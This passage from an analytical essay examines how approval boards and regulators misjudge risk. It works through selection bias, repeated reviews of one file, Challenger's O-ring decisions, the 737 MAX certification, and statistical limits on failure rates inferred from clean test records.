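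None of the five facilities could give GAO a complete and accurate list of the providers they had reviewed. GAO found 16 more reviewed providers in committee meeting minutes. GAO warns that the five facilities do not represent the whole VA. Neither study covers private hospitals, which have different managers and different reasons to keep quiet.

### Aaron Alexis's security clearance

On 16 September 2013 Aaron Alexis, a former Navy reservist who worked for a computer contractor, shot 12 people dead at the Washington Navy Yard before police killed him. He held a Secret clearance that the Navy had granted in March 2008. Various people knew things about him that counted against it:

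| Fact | Who knew | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle police arrested him in 2004 | The police and the background investigators | The Navy learned of the arrest before it granted the clearance |
| He had shot out a car's tyres and told police he had blacked out in anger | The police | The Navy found out after the killings |
| He left the arrest off his clearance form | The investigators | The Navy knew and accepted his explanation |
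| Police arrested him several more times during his Navy service | The police | He kept the clearance |
| He reported hearing voices a few weeks before the shooting | His employer | He kept the clearance |

A fingerprint check had turned up the 2004 arrest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Yard shooter's personnel report left out gun-related details*. The Office of Personnel Management, the federal agency responsible for the background check, then had Alexis interviewed. According to ClearanceJobs (2013), he said he had deflated someone's tyres and had not mentioned the arrest because the charge was dismissed. The agency's report to the Navy did not mention a gun. The Navy therefore knew he had given a false answer on the form, but its description of the incident came from him.

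Accounts differ on why nobody had the police report. Mediaite's *Navy Yard Shooter Lied About Arrest, Debts in Background Check* reported soon after the shooting that Seattle police had declined to share information. A month later, the agency's acting director told a Senate committee that the private contractor that did the check had not tried to get the report (ABC News, *US Official Makes 'Shocking' Admission About Navy Yard Shooting*, 2013). Both accounts could be partly true. The House Oversight Committee's *Slipping Through the Cracks* (2014) found that the agency kept a list of 450 police departments that did not cooperate with background checks, including Seattle's. An investigator who expects a refusal may not ask, much as the BBA's staff had got used to certificate holders ignoring their letters.

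The more urgent warnings came in 2013, when Alexis said that three people were following him and that an "ultrasonic device" was pinning him to his bed. Police who came to his Rhode Island hotel learned that he had taken the bed apart to look for someone underneath. Executives at his company met to discuss him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Investigation says Navy Yard rampage could have been prevented* (2014). The Pentagon's review found that the Navy had not followed up gaps in the original background check, and that the Navy and the Defense Department had repeatedly broken their own rules for monitoring him during and after his service.

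At that point no board was due to make a decision about Alexis. A Secret clearance was normally reinvestigated only every ten years, so his next full review would have come around 2018. The American government has since been replacing these periodic reinvestigations with continuous vetting, in which computers check criminal, financial and other records for as long as someone holds a clearance. An arrest can then prompt a review within days instead of years.

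Continuous vetting would probably have helped with his later arrests, if the police entered them in a database that the system searches. It would have helped less with the gun incident if the entry gave only the charge, malicious mischief. The events in the hotel might have produced no entry, since hearing voices is not an offence. To show that continuous vetting works, the government would need to count the dangerous cases it catches earlier than the old schedule would have, the cases it misses and the false alarms, because the number of alerts alone is weak evidence.

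### Where the information stopped

In the Worboys case, the ministry sent the panel an incomplete file, and the panel did not ask for more. The dossier pointed to the missing evidence, one important document was a public judgment, and the panel had the power to request the rest.

A hospital that searches the data bank cannot tell when a report is missing, because a doctor whom nobody reported looks the same as a doctor with nothing to report. To get the missing information, the new hospital needs the previous one to send the report, or it has to telephone and ask.

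The Navy had a summary of the arrest from an official source, but it left out the most alarming detail. The Navy might have asked questions if it had received no explanation, but the mild one it received gave it little reason to. After the shooting, the Navy recommended that background reports include all available police documents, according to The Washington Times (2013), so that decision-makers would no longer depend on summaries written by others.

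### Why disasters are a biased sample

Investigators look for gaps in a file after something has gone wrong, and they usually find some. That doesn't prove the gaps caused the harm, because files that led to no harm may have just as many. GAO examined more ordinary files, which is rare. It chose its cases because somebody had raised a concern, not because a patient had died. The facilities could find no documents for seven of 33 detailed reviews of doctors' past care.

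An invented example shows how little the disasters alone reveal. Suppose that boards approve 1,000 people, 800 of them on files with a gap:

| | Serious harm after a file with a gap | Serious harm after a complete file | Share of harmful cases with a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps make no difference (2% risk either way) | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| Gaps double the risk (2% instead of 1%) | 16 | 2 | 89% |

An inquiry into every harmful case would find a gap in the file in at least four out of five of them, whether gaps were harmless or doubled the risk. To learn whether gaps raise the risk, the inquiry would also have to examine approvals that turned out well.

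Hindsight also complicates the Pentagon reviewers' judgment that better vetting could have prevented the shooting, because they already knew what Alexis had done. Police records of the 2004 incident would have raised "serious red flags" about his clearance, according to The Hill's *DOD left in the dark on Navy Yard shooter’s criminal past*. But those records would have been a poor predictor of mass murder, since very few people who once shot at a car go on to commit it. Refusing the clearance might have kept him out of the Navy Yard without making him less dangerous elsewhere.

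The Worboys case is less open to this objection, because he had committed no new crime by the time the judges ruled, and they concentrated on what the panel could have found out when it made its decision. But the case is even more highly selected, because nobody had previously challenged a parole decision to release someone. The courts had therefore examined only one of all the releases the Board had ever directed. It is unknown how many of the others rested on equally thin files and did no harm.

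Rates of serious reoffending after parole can set a limit on how often releases of all kinds end badly. If 1 in 100 released prisoners went on to commit a serious offence, and every file were incomplete, then 99 per cent of releases on incomplete files would have been harmless. Measuring the effect of the gaps would require comparing the rates for complete and incomplete files. These rates also count only the offences that come to light, and Worboys's first trial led to convictions for attacks on only 12 of the 90 women he now accepts attacking. The rates also cannot include prisoners who were refused parole but would have done no harm.

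## What changes when the same approval is repeated?

Most boards decide on the same person or product more than once. By the fifth decision, the record may show four earlier approvals and years without an accident, and the members will naturally feel more confident than the first board did. Whether they should be more confident depends on what the earlier boards looked at and what has since dropped out of the record.

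### Five reviews of one file

Suppose that 10 per cent of products have a serious defect, a review misses the defect 40 per cent of the time, and it never rejects a sound product. Of every 1,000 products, 900 sound ones and 40 defective ones pass their first review. A product that has passed therefore has a 4.3 per cent chance of being defective (40 ÷ 940).

If a second board runs its own tests, it will catch 24 of those 40. After five independent reviews, about one of the 901 products still approved is defective, or 0.1 per cent. But if the 40 got through because the test that would have exposed them is missing from the file, and all five boards read that same file, then the same 40 pass every time and the four later approvals add no evidence.

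| Clean reviews so far | Chance of a defect, independent reviews | Chance of a defect, same file | Chance of a defect, mixed case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 4.3% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 4.3% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 4.3% | 2.2% |

In the mixed case, 20 of every 100 defects leave no trace in the file, and in each review the board misses a quarter of the other 80 through inattention. Further reviews can catch the defects missed through inattention, but the risk never falls below about 2.2 per cent, however many boards read the file.

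A board that mistakes five readings of one file for five independent reviews will underestimate the risk by a factor of nearly forty. Dietrich's formula for pooling opinions avoids this double counting by dividing out the evidence that everyone shares. A renewal board could do the same if it knew what the earlier boards had relied on, but it can't learn that from an approval alone. For example, the BBA did not ask about fire tests when it reviewed the Reynobond certificate in 2011, so its review added an approval to the record but no evidence about fire. Trouble-free use between reviews can be new evidence, and statisticians can calculate how much it proves, but the renewals themselves don't add to that evidence.

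### Trying until a board says yes

Refusals can also disappear from the record. An unsafe applicant with a 10 per cent chance of passing each independent review has a 41 per cent chance of passing at least once in five tries (1 − 0.9⁵).

Suppose safe applicants pass 90 per cent of the time, and 900 of 1,000 applicants are safe. Anyone whom the board refuses applies again:

| Attempt | Safe applicants approved | Unsafe applicants approved | Chance that an applicant approved at this attempt is safe |
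|---|---|---|---|
| First | 810 | 10 | 99% |
| Second | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| Third | 8 | 8 | 50% |
| Fourth | 1 | 7 | 10% |
| Fifth | 0 | 7 | 1% |

At the 80 per cent threshold from the earlier examples, a board should accept a pass at the second attempt but not at the third. The second attempt mostly passes safe applicants who were unlucky the first time. By the third, most safe applicants have already passed, and 81 of the 90 still trying are unsafe. A board that doesn't know about the earlier refusals will treat every pass as a first-time pass and assume it is 99 per cent reliable.

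The table assumes that the applicant stays the same, but a manufacturer may have fixed the fault, and parole boards hold further hearings largely because prisoners can change. An old refusal should then count for less, but to judge how much less, the new board needs to know why the old one refused. It may not even know about the refusal if the applicant has gone elsewhere, as when a doctor turned down by one hospital applies to another. The same arithmetic applies to a manufacturer that repeats a test until the product passes and then submits only that result.

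### Outcomes that a board never sees

Boards could correct some of these errors if they learned how their decisions turned out, but they usually learn only about the people and products they approved. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes this difficulty in bail decisions. The court can find out whether a defendant would return for his hearing only if the judge releases him.

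Suppose a board refuses 300 of 1,000 applicants, and 2 per cent of the 700 it approves later do harm. It would see the same results whether all 300 refused applicants were dangerous or none were. Repeating the decision doesn't help, because a board that always refuses applicants with a certain history will never see one of them do well, so its belief about them can go uncorrected however many decisions it makes.

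The problem also arises when someone wants to compare a board with a possible replacement. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that made very small loans and wanted to know whether software could choose borrowers better than its loan officers. Repayment records showed who was right when the software would have refused someone an officer had approved. But if an officer had refused someone the software would have approved, there was no loan and so no repayment record. If there were 100 such people, any number from 0 to 100 might have defaulted.

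D'Amour explains a partial solution by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who compare human decision-makers with and without software to advise them. The method would also work for two parole panels. Say that chance decides which panel hears which case, and each hears 1,000:

| | Panel A | Panel B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 600 | 700 | 100 |
| Approved and later did harm | 12 | 30 | 18 |
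| Approved and did no harm | 588 | 670 | 82 |

Since the cases were assigned at random, both panels should have had about the same number of harmless applicants. Panel B approved 82 more of them, so it must have wrongly refused about 82 fewer, though neither panel's total number of wrong refusals is known. If a wrong approval is four times as bad as a wrong refusal, Panel B's 18 extra wrong approvals are as bad as 72 wrong refusals. That is slightly fewer than the roughly 82 it avoided, so Panel B did slightly better overall.

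This works only if the outcome doesn't depend on which panel made the decision, and small differences like these could easily be due to chance. It also can't show what would happen to applicants whom both panels refuse. But a body with several panels can still learn something about its refusals by allocating cases at random and keeping count.

### How O-ring damage became acceptable

NASA approved the same rocket boosters before every flight of the space shuttle. Engineers and managers from NASA and its contractors held a series of flight readiness reviews, ending with one at Level I, the highest level of the shuttle programme. On 28 January 1986 Challenger took off on the 25th shuttle flight and broke up 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the boosters.

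Each booster consisted of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between them, the second as a backup to the first. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch either ring, according to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*.

The first warning came in 1977, four years before a shuttle flew. Thiokol filled a booster case with water under high pressure, and the joint opened slightly, although the company's analysis had predicted that it would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He also drafted two memos of protest, which his branch chief signed and sent in 1978 and 1979. The Commission found no reply to either memo, and Thiokol apparently never received copies.

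In 1980 NASA classified the joint as having a backup. But according to the text of the entry, nobody could verify that the second ring would work as a backup once the pressure in the motor passed about 40 per cent of its expected maximum. NASA kept this classification for the first five flights.

On the second flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into one of the first rings, the deepest erosion ever found on a first ring in this type of joint on a recovered booster. Nobody reported it to the Level I review for the next flight or entered it in Marshall's problem-tracking system. In mid-1982, after further tests, Marshall's managers accepted that the second ring was not a reliable backup. In December they reclassified the joint as "Criticality 1", which meant that the failure of a single part could destroy the shuttle, but flights continued with the same joint.

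In April 1985 gas burned 0.171 inches into the first ring in a different joint, at the nozzle, and reached the second. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, wrote in the Online Ethics Center's *Early Evidence of a Temperature Effect* that the first ring might never have sealed during the two minutes the booster fired. He feared the same thing could happen in the joints between segments, especially in cold weather. In July NASA imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on further flights until someone resolved the problem or waived the bar. The manager of the booster project at Marshall waived it for one flight after another. The Rogers Commission found that at the last review meeting before Challenger's launch, nobody identified any problem with the boosters.

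The Commission concluded that, as damage appeared, NASA and Thiokol increased the amount they considered acceptable. Each safe return seemed to show that the boosters could tolerate the latest damage. But a safe return is weak evidence that a joint is sound if even a dangerous joint would usually hold. For illustration, if a shuttle always came home with a sound joint and came home 95 times in 100 with a dangerous one, a safe return would favour a sound joint by only 100 to 95. If a badly eroded ring were three times as likely with a dangerous joint as with a sound one, one eroded ring would outweigh 21 safe returns.

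### The flights that were missing from the graph

On the night before the launch, people at Thiokol, Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center held a three-hour teleconference about the weather. The forecast for the morning was 31°F, and the coldest previous launch had been at 53°F. Cold rubber is harder and takes longer to seal a gap, as Thiokol stated in its message to NASA that night.

*Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, 1989), partly reprinted in Cherry's *Challenger*, describes the discussion. The participants had a graph of the seven flights on which heat had damaged O-rings in the joints between segments. The coldest flight had the most damage, but the warmest of the seven, at 75°F, had the second most. The points formed a rough U, and the participants concluded that the flight history contained no evidence of a temperature effect. Some still wanted to wait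 until the temperature rose above 53°F, but Thiokol's final recommendation was to launch.

The graph left out the flights with no damage, because the people who prepared it thought those flights had nothing to contribute. They contributed most of the evidence. All four launches below 65°F had damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones only about once in 250 times. (This slightly exaggerates the strength of the evidence, because nobody chose the dividing line before seeing the data.)

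An inquiry that examines only disasters makes the same mistake. The engineers were also unlucky. Cherry points out that if the 75-degree flight had damaged one ring instead of two, even the incomplete graph might have led them to the right answer.

Dalal and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to all 23 earlier flights with data. They estimated that a launch at 31°F had at least a 13 per cent chance of catastrophic failure in one of these joints. Waiting until 60°F would still have left a chance of about 2 per cent. The estimate for 31°F is uncertain because it extends the curve 22 degrees below the coldest flight, and the statisticians already knew that the launch had ended in disaster. NASA had little interest in such calculations at the time. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes NASA's former head of reliability as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything."

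Even with a 13 per cent chance of disaster, Challenger would probably have returned safely. The next readiness review would then have had another successful launch on record, this one at 31 degrees, and it would have been harder to object to a launch at 40 degrees.

### Did people stop noticing the danger?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known explanation, the normalisation of deviance, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). People gradually accept something that violates their original standard, because each violation is only a little worse than the last one they accepted. In her account, the managers followed the review procedure and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. At each review they came to treat a surprising result as an acceptable risk, and the next review started from that judgement.

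One objection is that several people closest to the joint never came to see the damage as normal. Ray protested for years, and Boisjoly grew more alarmed with time. The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers warned that the cold could lead to disaster, and managers overruled them, according to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center.

Senior officials also could not get used to damage that nobody had told them about. The Rogers Commission put much of the blame on managers at Marshall and Thiokol, who knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous and did not inform the people above them. In its chapter on NASA's "silent safety program", the Commission also said it was surprised that nobody had invited a safety representative to the teleconference. A third explanation is time pressure. The House Committee on Science and Technology blamed NASA's goal of 24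 flights a year, which would make managers reluctant to stop flying whatever they thought of the rings.

These explanations can all be partly true, because they apply to different people. Vaughan's best fits the middle managers, who saw the damage after each flight and kept approving the next one. It fits the engineers badly, and the top officials' main problem was an incomplete file. A tight schedule would have made it easier for the managers to believe the joint was safe enough, and harder for anyone to stop the launches.

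### The 737 MAX and the sensor that hadn't changed

NASA reviewed the whole vehicle before each flight, but many repeated approvals cover only what is new. European re-certification of medical devices largely works this way, and an AI developer might review the next version of a model the same way. This saves a lot of work, but it can miss how a new part interacts with an old one.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967. Fifty years later, it approved the 737 MAX by amending the original certificate. The FAA's Changed Product Rule required Boeing to show that the changed parts of the aircraft, and any parts the changes affected, met the applicable standards. Boeing did not have to reassess the rest.

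One of the additions was MCAS, software that could move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX in March 2019, both after MCAS had activated. The crashes killed 346 people, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019).

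The FAA asked a panel from nine countries and the European Union's aviation authority to examine how it had certified the 737 MAX's flight controls. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019), found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule, and that the rule worked well for separate changes but did not adequately address how changes add up or how they affect the rest of the aircraft and the crew.

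The clearest example involves the sensors that measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Boeing had not changed these sensors, and MCAS did not affect them, so reviewers of the changes had no reason to include them. But MCAS responded to the angle of attack, so a false sensor reading could activate it, and both accidents appeared to involve this combination. The panel recommended that reviews also cover anything that affects a change. FAA (2021) later listed the reliance on a single sensor as the first of the safety issues that Boeing had to resolve.

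The MAX also inherited old assumptions about pilots. Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond correctly to a false MCAS activation within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so it would move little more than one degree in that time, which should be easy to correct. The assumed reaction time came from guidance for test pilots, who know which fault to expect, and part of it went back to 1968. A NASA study had found that working airline pilots took substantially longer. The calculation also covered only one activation, but MCAS could reset itself and push the nose down again, which was the FAA's second safety issue.

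### What the FAA knew about MCAS

Boeing originally designed MCAS for steep turns at high speed. During flight tests, Boeing extended the software to low speeds because the aircraft handled unacceptably as it approached a stall. The Joint Authorities Technical Review describes this as a change from a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive one. Boeing did not consistently update its safety assessments to reflect the change, and nobody designed a test of how pilots would cope with MCAS.

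The panel wrote that the FAA was "not completely unaware" of MCAS. Information about it had reached separate groups within the agency in fragments, and none of them could easily see what the whole system might do. This resembles a hidden profile, except that the people with the facts never met as a group. The draft of the pilots' operating manual described MCAS but the final version did not, so the FAA group that decides what training pilots need did not fully understand the system. The agency had also delegated many of its checks to Boeing employees, some of whom reportedly worked under undue pressure, and it had too few experienced engineers to supervise them.

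The panel believed that if the FAA's technical staff had known all the details, they would probably have demanded a separate analysis of MCAS. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' main means of raising the nose. The panel was judging in hindsight and knew what to look for, but whether the stabiliser could do this seems an obvious question for anyone who had the whole description.

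The failure combined selective disclosure by Boeing with the FAA's failure to pool what its staff knew. In January 2021 Boeing admitted, in an agreement with the US Justice Department, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group about MCAS. (A jury later acquitted one of them of fraud.) The training group might still have learned the truth from colleagues elsewhere in the FAA.

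Congress responded in December 2020 by passing the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers of large passenger aircraft must now give the FAA safety-critical information, even about work the FAA has delegated to them. This includes the functions and possible failures of any system, such as MCAS, that can change the aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. Disclosure helps only if someone at the FAA then puts the information together. The Act also required the FAA to work with other countries on reforming the approval of changed aircraft, but did not itself rewrite the Changed Product Rule.

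### Do boards improve with practice?

Greitemeyer and colleagues' experiment on advocacy, in which each member argues for an assigned option, also tested whether groups that decide repeatedly, as a monthly board does, learn to pool information better. They gave 28 groups of three students four decisions in a row, such as which apartment to rent or which manager to hire. The first three were hidden profiles. In the fourth, each member's own facts already favoured the best option. The groups received no feedback until the end.

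The groups that discussed the cases freely brought up no more of their unshared facts in the later decisions than in the first. In the groups that used advocacy, the proportion rose from 37 per cent in the first decision to 49 per cent in the fourth.

Neither kind of group learned to solve hidden profiles. They chose the best option in 14 per cent of cases in the first round, none in the second and 7 per cent in the third, whereas guessing would have been right one time in three. They never chose it unless at least one member had preferred it from the start. In the fourth round, where no one had misleading information, 89 per cent of groups chose correctly. With so few groups, Greitemeyer and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate improvement, but success rates were so low that most groups would still have chosen wrongly even with one.

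Making four decisions in two and a half hours is very different from serving on a board for years. In the FDA transcripts, committees whose members had sat together more often had broader discussions, though there may be other reasons for this. But the lack of feedback makes the experiment more realistic. Greitemeyer and colleagues note that real groups hardly ever learn that another choice would have been better unless the one they made fails completely. A group repeatedly told that it had chosen wrongly might start to distrust its first impressions, but approval boards seldom get such feedback.

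## How much safety does a clean record prove?

Before Challenger's last flight, the space shuttle had flown 24 times and returned safely every time. That record is evidence of safety. To measure how strong the evidence is, we can calculate the highest failure rate at which 24 safe flights in a row would not be surprising.

If each trial fails with probability *p*, whatever happens in the others, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually call a result surprising if it would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. The upper limit on the failure rate is therefore the value of *p* that makes (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* explains for small medical trials:

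upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The shortcut works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the shortcut to surgeons who have never seen a particular complication, provided they have operated on more than 30 patients.

| Trials without a failure | 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate |
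|---|---|
| 24 | 12% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

NASA, then, could not have ruled out losing one shuttle in every nine flights from its flight record alone. Supporting a limit on the failure rate that is ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. A single failure would raise the number of trials needed for a limit of 1 in 10,000 from 30,000 to about 47,000.

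The 95 per cent means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record. The chance that this system is below the limit also depends on the prior odds, as in the earlier examples. The limit is not a best estimate of the failure rate either. A system that fails once in 1,000 trials on average has a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 trials without a failure, and it would then get the same limit, 0.3 per cent, as a perfect system.

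Adding several upper limits together exaggerates the risk. Suppose a machine has ten parts, and each has passed all 1,000 of its own trials. The limit on each part's failure rate is about 0.3 per cent, so the ten limits add up to about 3 per cent. But if the parts' actual failure rates added up to more than about 0.3 per cent, the 10,000 trials would probably have produced at least one failure, so the right limit for the whole machine is about 0.3 per cent. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that pessimism compounds in this way when people combine such figures.

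### What gaps do to the calculation

The formula assumes that the trials involved the same system the board is approving, under the conditions in which people will use it, and that somebody noticed every failure. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) sets similar conditions for manufacturers who want to rely on a product's past service. It adds that the records must include all the time in use, and that a product with a corrected bug usually counts as a different product. The correction was probably an improvement, but it may have introduced new faults, and the old record can't show whether it did.

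The European rocket Ariane 5 is an example of changed conditions. It reused a guidance unit from Ariane 4, and the engineers reduced their testing because of the unit's good record. The software had no protection against one measurement growing too large, because that measurement was thought to have a wide margin on Ariane 4. Even if we credit the unit with all 116 missions that Ariane 4 flew up to 2003, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 2.6 per cent a flight. Ariane 5 had a greater horizontal acceleration, which made both the main unit and its backup fail on the first flight in June 1996.

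Conditions can also change without anybody deciding to change them. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave at least six massive overdoses to patients between 1985 and 1987. One of its software faults appeared only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds. Operators needed practice to type that fast, so the fault became more dangerous as they grew more skilled. On Schäbe and Braband's rough assumptions, the machines had given about 50,000 treatments before the first overdose, which puts the upper limit on the overdose rate at 6 in 100,000 treatments. By January 1987 they had given about 100,000 treatments, with six overdoses.

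If people notice only some of the failures, the upper limit on the failure rate has to be divided by the fraction they notice. If they notice half, the limit after 1,000 apparently clean trials is 0.6 per cent. If they notice one in nine, which is the proportion of reportable doctors that the VA medical centres reported, the limit is 2.7 per cent. When a study finds that a treatment caused no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

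Selective disclosure is a more serious problem because no correction factor can account for it. If the applicant chose which trials to send, 1,000 clean trials show only that at least 1,000 trials were clean.

Records can also list every failure without saying what kind each one was. Suppose a safety monitor in a driverless car makes four mistakes in 50,000 decisions. The car may have braked four times for no reason or failed four times to brake for a pedestrian. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from such records even when they try to be cautious.

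### Starting from the worst reasonable belief

The 3/*n* limit is the same for a careful manufacturer and a careless one. Bayesian methods let an assessor take into account what they know about how the manufacturer designed and checked the system. But these methods normally require a complete prior, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate. Few people could justify one, and when the data contain no failures, the answer depends heavily on the choice of prior.

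In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports. The assessor then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the claim the least support.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this to driverless cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. A widely cited study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated that a driverless car would need 275 million miles without a fatality, as the 3/*n* rule implies, to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was at least as safe.

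Now suppose the manufacturer aims for a car 100 times safer than human drivers, and the assessor is 90 per cent confident before any road testing that it has succeeded. The assessor has no view about how bad the car is otherwise. The worst prior that fits this belief allows only two possibilities:

- With 90 per cent probability, the car only just meets its goal. It would then drive 69 million miles without a fatality 99 per cent of the time.
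- With 10 per cent probability, the car is very slightly more dangerous than a human driver, which is the hardest kind of unsafe car to detect. It would drive the same distance without a fatality 47 per cent of the time.

A clean record of 69 million miles therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2.1 in favour of safety. It raises the odds of safety from 9:1 to 19:1, which is a probability of 95 per cent. The assessor needs only a quarter of the miles in the RAND calculation.

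Almost all of that confidence existed before the road test. An unacceptable car would have passed this test nearly half the time, so the case for the car depends on whether the 90 per cent was justified. An assessor who begins with 10 per cent confidence needs 476 million miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the starting figure on how many similar systems that passed similar checks later turned out to be safe. A board whose file lacks those checks has no good reason to start at 90 per cent. The method also cannot support a claim that the car is better than its goal, however many clean miles it drives.

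Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that "it is better to be candid than conservative", because deliberately pessimistic figures may backfire when used in later calculations. For example, a hospital that compares a new treatment's worst case with an old treatment's average may reject the better treatment. This is a good reason not to use a worst case as an estimate, but it has less force when a board only wants to know whether a claim holds under the most pessimistic reasonable reading of the evidence.

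The worst-case prior depends on the claim being assessed, as Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. If the aim is to show that a car's fatality rate is below a limit, the worst case is a car whose rate is just above it. That is a mild case for predicting the number of deaths, so reusing the same prior would make the prediction too optimistic.

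### When a record is too clean

So far, every clean trial has made the system look safer. This may not hold if the trials might be correlated, so that one success makes the next more likely whatever the quality of the system. For instance, all the tests may be too easy, or the program that checks the results may miss failures.

Suppose a system is acceptable if it fails less than once in 10,000 runs. Before testing, an assessor gives a 75 per cent chance that it fails once in 100,000 runs. She gives a 20 per cent chance that it fails slightly more than once in 10,000 runs and that the tests can detect these failures, and a 5 per cent chance that it fails just as often but the tests cannot detect the failures.

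| Runs without a failure | Chance that the system is acceptable |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 85% |
| 35,000 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 85% |
| 200,000 | 67% |
| 500,000 | 9% |

At first, clean runs raise her confidence because they make an ordinary bad system less likely. By 35,000 runs they have nearly ruled that out, leaving either a good system or useless tests. Further clean runs then favour useless tests, because even a good system should fail now and then. A good system would get through 500,000 runs without a failure less than 1 per cent of the time, while useless tests would produce that record almost every time.

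These numbers are invented, but Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, proved the general result. If an assessor allows any chance that test results are positively correlated, her worst-case confidence rises to a peak as successful tests accumulate, then falls towards zero. In the extreme case, where the tests either all succeed or all fail, a system with a failure probability slightly above 1 in 10,000 per test has about a 99.99 per cent chance of passing them all, however many there are.

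How soon confidence falls depends on how good the assessor thinks the system might be. If she believes it may fail far less than once in 100,000 runs, a long clean record will seem less suspicious. If she thinks it may have no faults at all, her confidence never collapses. In the example, replacing the good system with a perfect one would make her confidence level off at about 94 per cent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, think a simple shutdown system in a nuclear power station could plausibly have no faults, but the software that drives a car could not.

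They also found that a record with a few scattered failures can eventually inspire more confidence than a spotless one, because the failures show that the tests can find faults. A board that receives a spotless record could ask the manufacturer to run the same tests on a version with a known fault.

### Evidence from an old version or setting

By the time a board reviews a new version, most of the operational evidence concerns the old one. Boards tend either to count all of it or to ignore it. Zhao and colleagues worked out an intermediate answer for their driverless car. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles without a fatality, and the assessor has some degree of confidence that the new version is no worse. To reach 95 per cent confidence that the new version is at least as safe as a human driver, it would need:

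| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a fatality |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

The old evidence counts in full only if the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one. One per cent of doubt adds 19 million miles to the driving required, because driving the old version can't show whether the new one is worse. At 80 per cent confidence, the new version needs more testing than the old one did, because the assessor had a direct reason to be 90 per cent confident in the old version's design, but for the new version she has only the comparison with the old. If she also has evidence about the new version's design, she should use it.

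Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, considered an unchanged car that has driven through the winter. Its manufacturer wants to show that it will fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 traffic situations in summer. The assessor is 80 per cent confident that the failure rate in each season is no higher than 1 in 10,000, and 90 per cent confident that summer is no worse than winter. With 200 clean runs in summer and none in winter, the worst-case confidence in the manufacturer's claim is 0.844. Adding 1,000 clean winter runs raises it only to about 0.899, and further winter runs add very little because they cannot remove the assessor's 10 per cent doubt about summer.

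The researchers say that the 1,000 winter runs are equivalent to about 120 summer runs. The two results are hard to reconcile, because the single-setting formula from the previous example, applied to summer runs alone, gives a confidence of 0.83 after 200 runs and 0.84 after 320, a much smaller gain. The short paper omits its proof, so we should treat the exact figures with caution. Either way, a run in the old setting is worth less than a run in the new one.

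Both calculations rely on the claim that the new version or setting is "no worse than the existing system". This claim is only about the chance of failure in each mile or situation, so it can be true even if ten times as many people use the new version and there are ten times as many accidents. It is also reassuring only if the existing system was safe.

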